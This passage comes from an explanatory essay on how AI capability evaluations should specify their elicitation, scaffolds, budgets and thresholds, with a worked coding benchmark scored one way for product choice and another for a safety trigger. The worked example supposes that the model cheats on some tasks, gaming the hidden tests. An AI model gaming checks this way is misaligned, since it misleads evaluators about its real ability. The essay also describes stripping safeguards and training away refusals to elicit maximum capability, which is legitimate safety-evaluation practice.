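The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes some of this binding on companies that sign it. Carro and colleagues report that signatories must run "state-of-the-art model evaluations" relevant to the risk in question. According to the Network, Appendix 3 of the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate "internal validity, external validity, and reproducibility".

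These phrases all affect elicitation. Reproducing a result requires knowing the scaffold and the budget. External validity means that results carry over to real conditions, so a test of misuse should involve roughly as much effort as real attackers would make. The "state of the art" changes, so a test that met the standard in 2025 may not meet it in 2026, even for the same model.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also judge their models against thresholds for dangerous capability, but they have described the elicitation behind those judgments differently. OpenAI assumed a multimillion-dollar adversary for gpt-oss, Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only variant for its biology tests of Mythos 5, and Google DeepMind's technical paper on safety refers to a motivated bad actor. Even if all three companies used the same test and cutoff, "below the threshold" could mean something different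 at each.

Suppose a rule requires extra safeguards once a model solves 50% of a set of tasks, but doesn't specify the elicitation. One company spends a day on its scaffold and gets 44%. Another spends a month on the scaffold for an equally capable model and gets 56%. Only the second has to add safeguards, so the rule rewards the company that tested less thoroughly. If each company keeps its elicitation the same and its new models gain 15 points a year, the first will reach 50% almost ten months after the second, although their models are equally capable throughout.

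A threshold therefore needs to specify the methods as well as the percentage. "50% for any team of four engineers with the weights, a month and $100,000 of computing" is still imprecise because engineers differ, but it gives both companies roughly the same obligation. The rule also needs a date or a schedule for retesting.

### One coding evaluation specified twice

Suppose a benchmark contains 300 bugs from private software projects, each with hidden tests to check the repair. Evaluators use 50 bugs for development and 250 for the final score. A software company wants to use the benchmark to choose a programming agent. The developer of one agent the company is considering wants to use it for a safety rule. The developer has promised to tighten security around the agent's weights before a well-funded group that stole them could use them to fix half of the bugs.

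| Entry | Choosing a product | Safety threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The version on sale on December 1, 2026 | The same version, plus copies that the evaluators fine-tune |
| Safeguards | On, with the usual fallback | Off |
| Scaffold and tools | The vendor's own | Any that the team can build or obtain |
| Elicitation | One day of writing instructions for each product | Four engineers for four weeks, with up to 1,000 training examples |
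| Inference budget | $5 per bug | $100 per bug |
| Attempts | One | Ten, with one success enough |
| Refusals | The fallback's answer counts, and no answer is a failure | Train the model not to refuse, and report a range for any refusals that remain |
| Cheating | Failure | Close the loophole and repeat every run of that task |
| Crash of the vendor's service | Failure after one retry | Run again |
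| Budget used up | Failure | Failure, with the number of such runs reported |
| Result | Success rate with a 95% interval, next to those of rival products | Success rate of the best setup found, as a lower bound |
| Decision | Weigh the success rate against the price | Tighten security at 40% |

Both versions use the same bugs, hidden tests and division into development and final tasks. In both, the evaluators resume from a saved state if their own software crashes.

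Most of the other entries differ because a thief, unlike a customer, could retrain the weights and would run the model without the vendor's classifiers or fallback model. The number of attempts differs because the company's programmers would have to check every proposed repair, whereas a thief might generate ten and test them automatically. Counting any success in ten would overstate what the thief could get unless the thief had tests about as good as the hidden ones.

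The versions treat cheating differently because an overestimate would hurt the company more, while an underestimate would hurt the safety team more. The safety version also sets its trigger at 40% instead of 50%, to allow for methods that the team didn't find in four weeks.

Suppose that in the product test the model fixes 76 of the 250 bugs by itself. The safeguards pass another 20 to the fallback model, which fixes 6. The model cheats on 8, the service crashes twice on each of 4 others, and the remaining 142 are ordinary failures. The score is 82 out of 250, or 32.8%, plus or minus about 6 points. In the safety test, the setup that did best on the development tasks fixes 115 of the 250, or 46.0%.

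Both scores are correct, but neither could replace the other. If the developer compared the 32.8% with its 40% trigger, it would leave its security unchanged, even though the other score is above the trigger. The company would expect too much of the product if it budgeted for 46% of its bugs to be fixed. The 13-point difference can't be attributed to any single entry because so many changed at once. To find out how much of it came from the safeguards, the evaluators would have to rerun the product test with only the safeguards switched off.

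NIST's center tests AI both in agency workflows and for national security. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* describes a partnership that includes "hands-on testing within real federal workflows", so that agencies can check AI tools before they use them. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that developers often give the center models with reduced or no safeguards for national security tests. If the center published a percentage from each kind of test under the same model's name, readers would need the test specifications to understand why the two percentages differed.

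### The case against detailed specification

Detailed specifications take time to write, and outside evaluators often have little money. The Network acknowledges that nobody has settled which of its recommendations these evaluators should put first. People may also fill in forms without testing any better. Carro and colleagues warn that factsheets written after an evaluation can make questionable practices look respectable, which is one reason they favor registering plans beforehand.

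The cost objection applies less to recording what the evaluator did than to running extra tests. Testing software can record the model, date, tools and budget automatically. *Frontier Lag* proposes a 13-item checklist and suggests that existing reporting standards could cover what they lack by adding seven fields. Running the whole test under several theories or scaffolds is much more expensive, and Jo and Wilson ask for their robustness checks only where feasible. A small team could reasonably skip those checks and still state its refusal rule in one sentence.

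Secrecy is a more serious concern. A full account of how evaluators got the most out of a model in a dangerous field could help an attacker do the same. Published questions can also end up in training data. Scale AI developed a chemistry test called DualChem with NIST's center and kept the questions away from the models. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that models learn widely distributed tests and "overfit" to them. Developers may also want to keep their scaffolds from competitors.

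A report can state the type and amount of elicitation without giving the exact method. A description such as "four engineers, four weeks, fine-tuning on 1,000 examples" is useful to a regulator but gives an attacker very little help. Evaluators can give the prompts, tasks and transcripts to a regulator or an outside auditor in confidence. The public then has to trust that auditor, which is a real loss, but a smaller one than having no specification. Companies can also benefit from disclosure. *Reproduce Claude's agentic search benchmark scores in the Messages API* (Li, 2026), a guide on Anthropic's developer site, publishes the scaffold settings behind some of Claude's scores so that outsiders can reproduce them. Settings that hardly matter in a short conversation can become critical when an agent makes more than 30 tool calls.

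The remaining objection is that scores will become harder to compare if every evaluator defines a different quantity. A buyer faced with ten scores and ten specifications may well give up comparing them and choose the highest score. NIST is already encouraging organizations to design tests around their own needs. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a second draft, NIST AI 200-2, which offers a method for building such tests in place of one-size-fits-all ones.

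A buyer would have trouble comparing those ten scores with or without the specifications, but a shared reference configuration would help. Evaluators in a field could agree on one scaffold, one budget and one rule for each kind of abnormal run, publish the resulting score for every model, and add other scores for particular purposes with the differences marked. ARC Prize does something like this when it lists a standard score next to one from a scaffold adapted to a company's models. The reference score would still favor models that suit the reference scaffold, so a buyer should use it to draw up a shortlist and then test those models in the setup its own staff will use.
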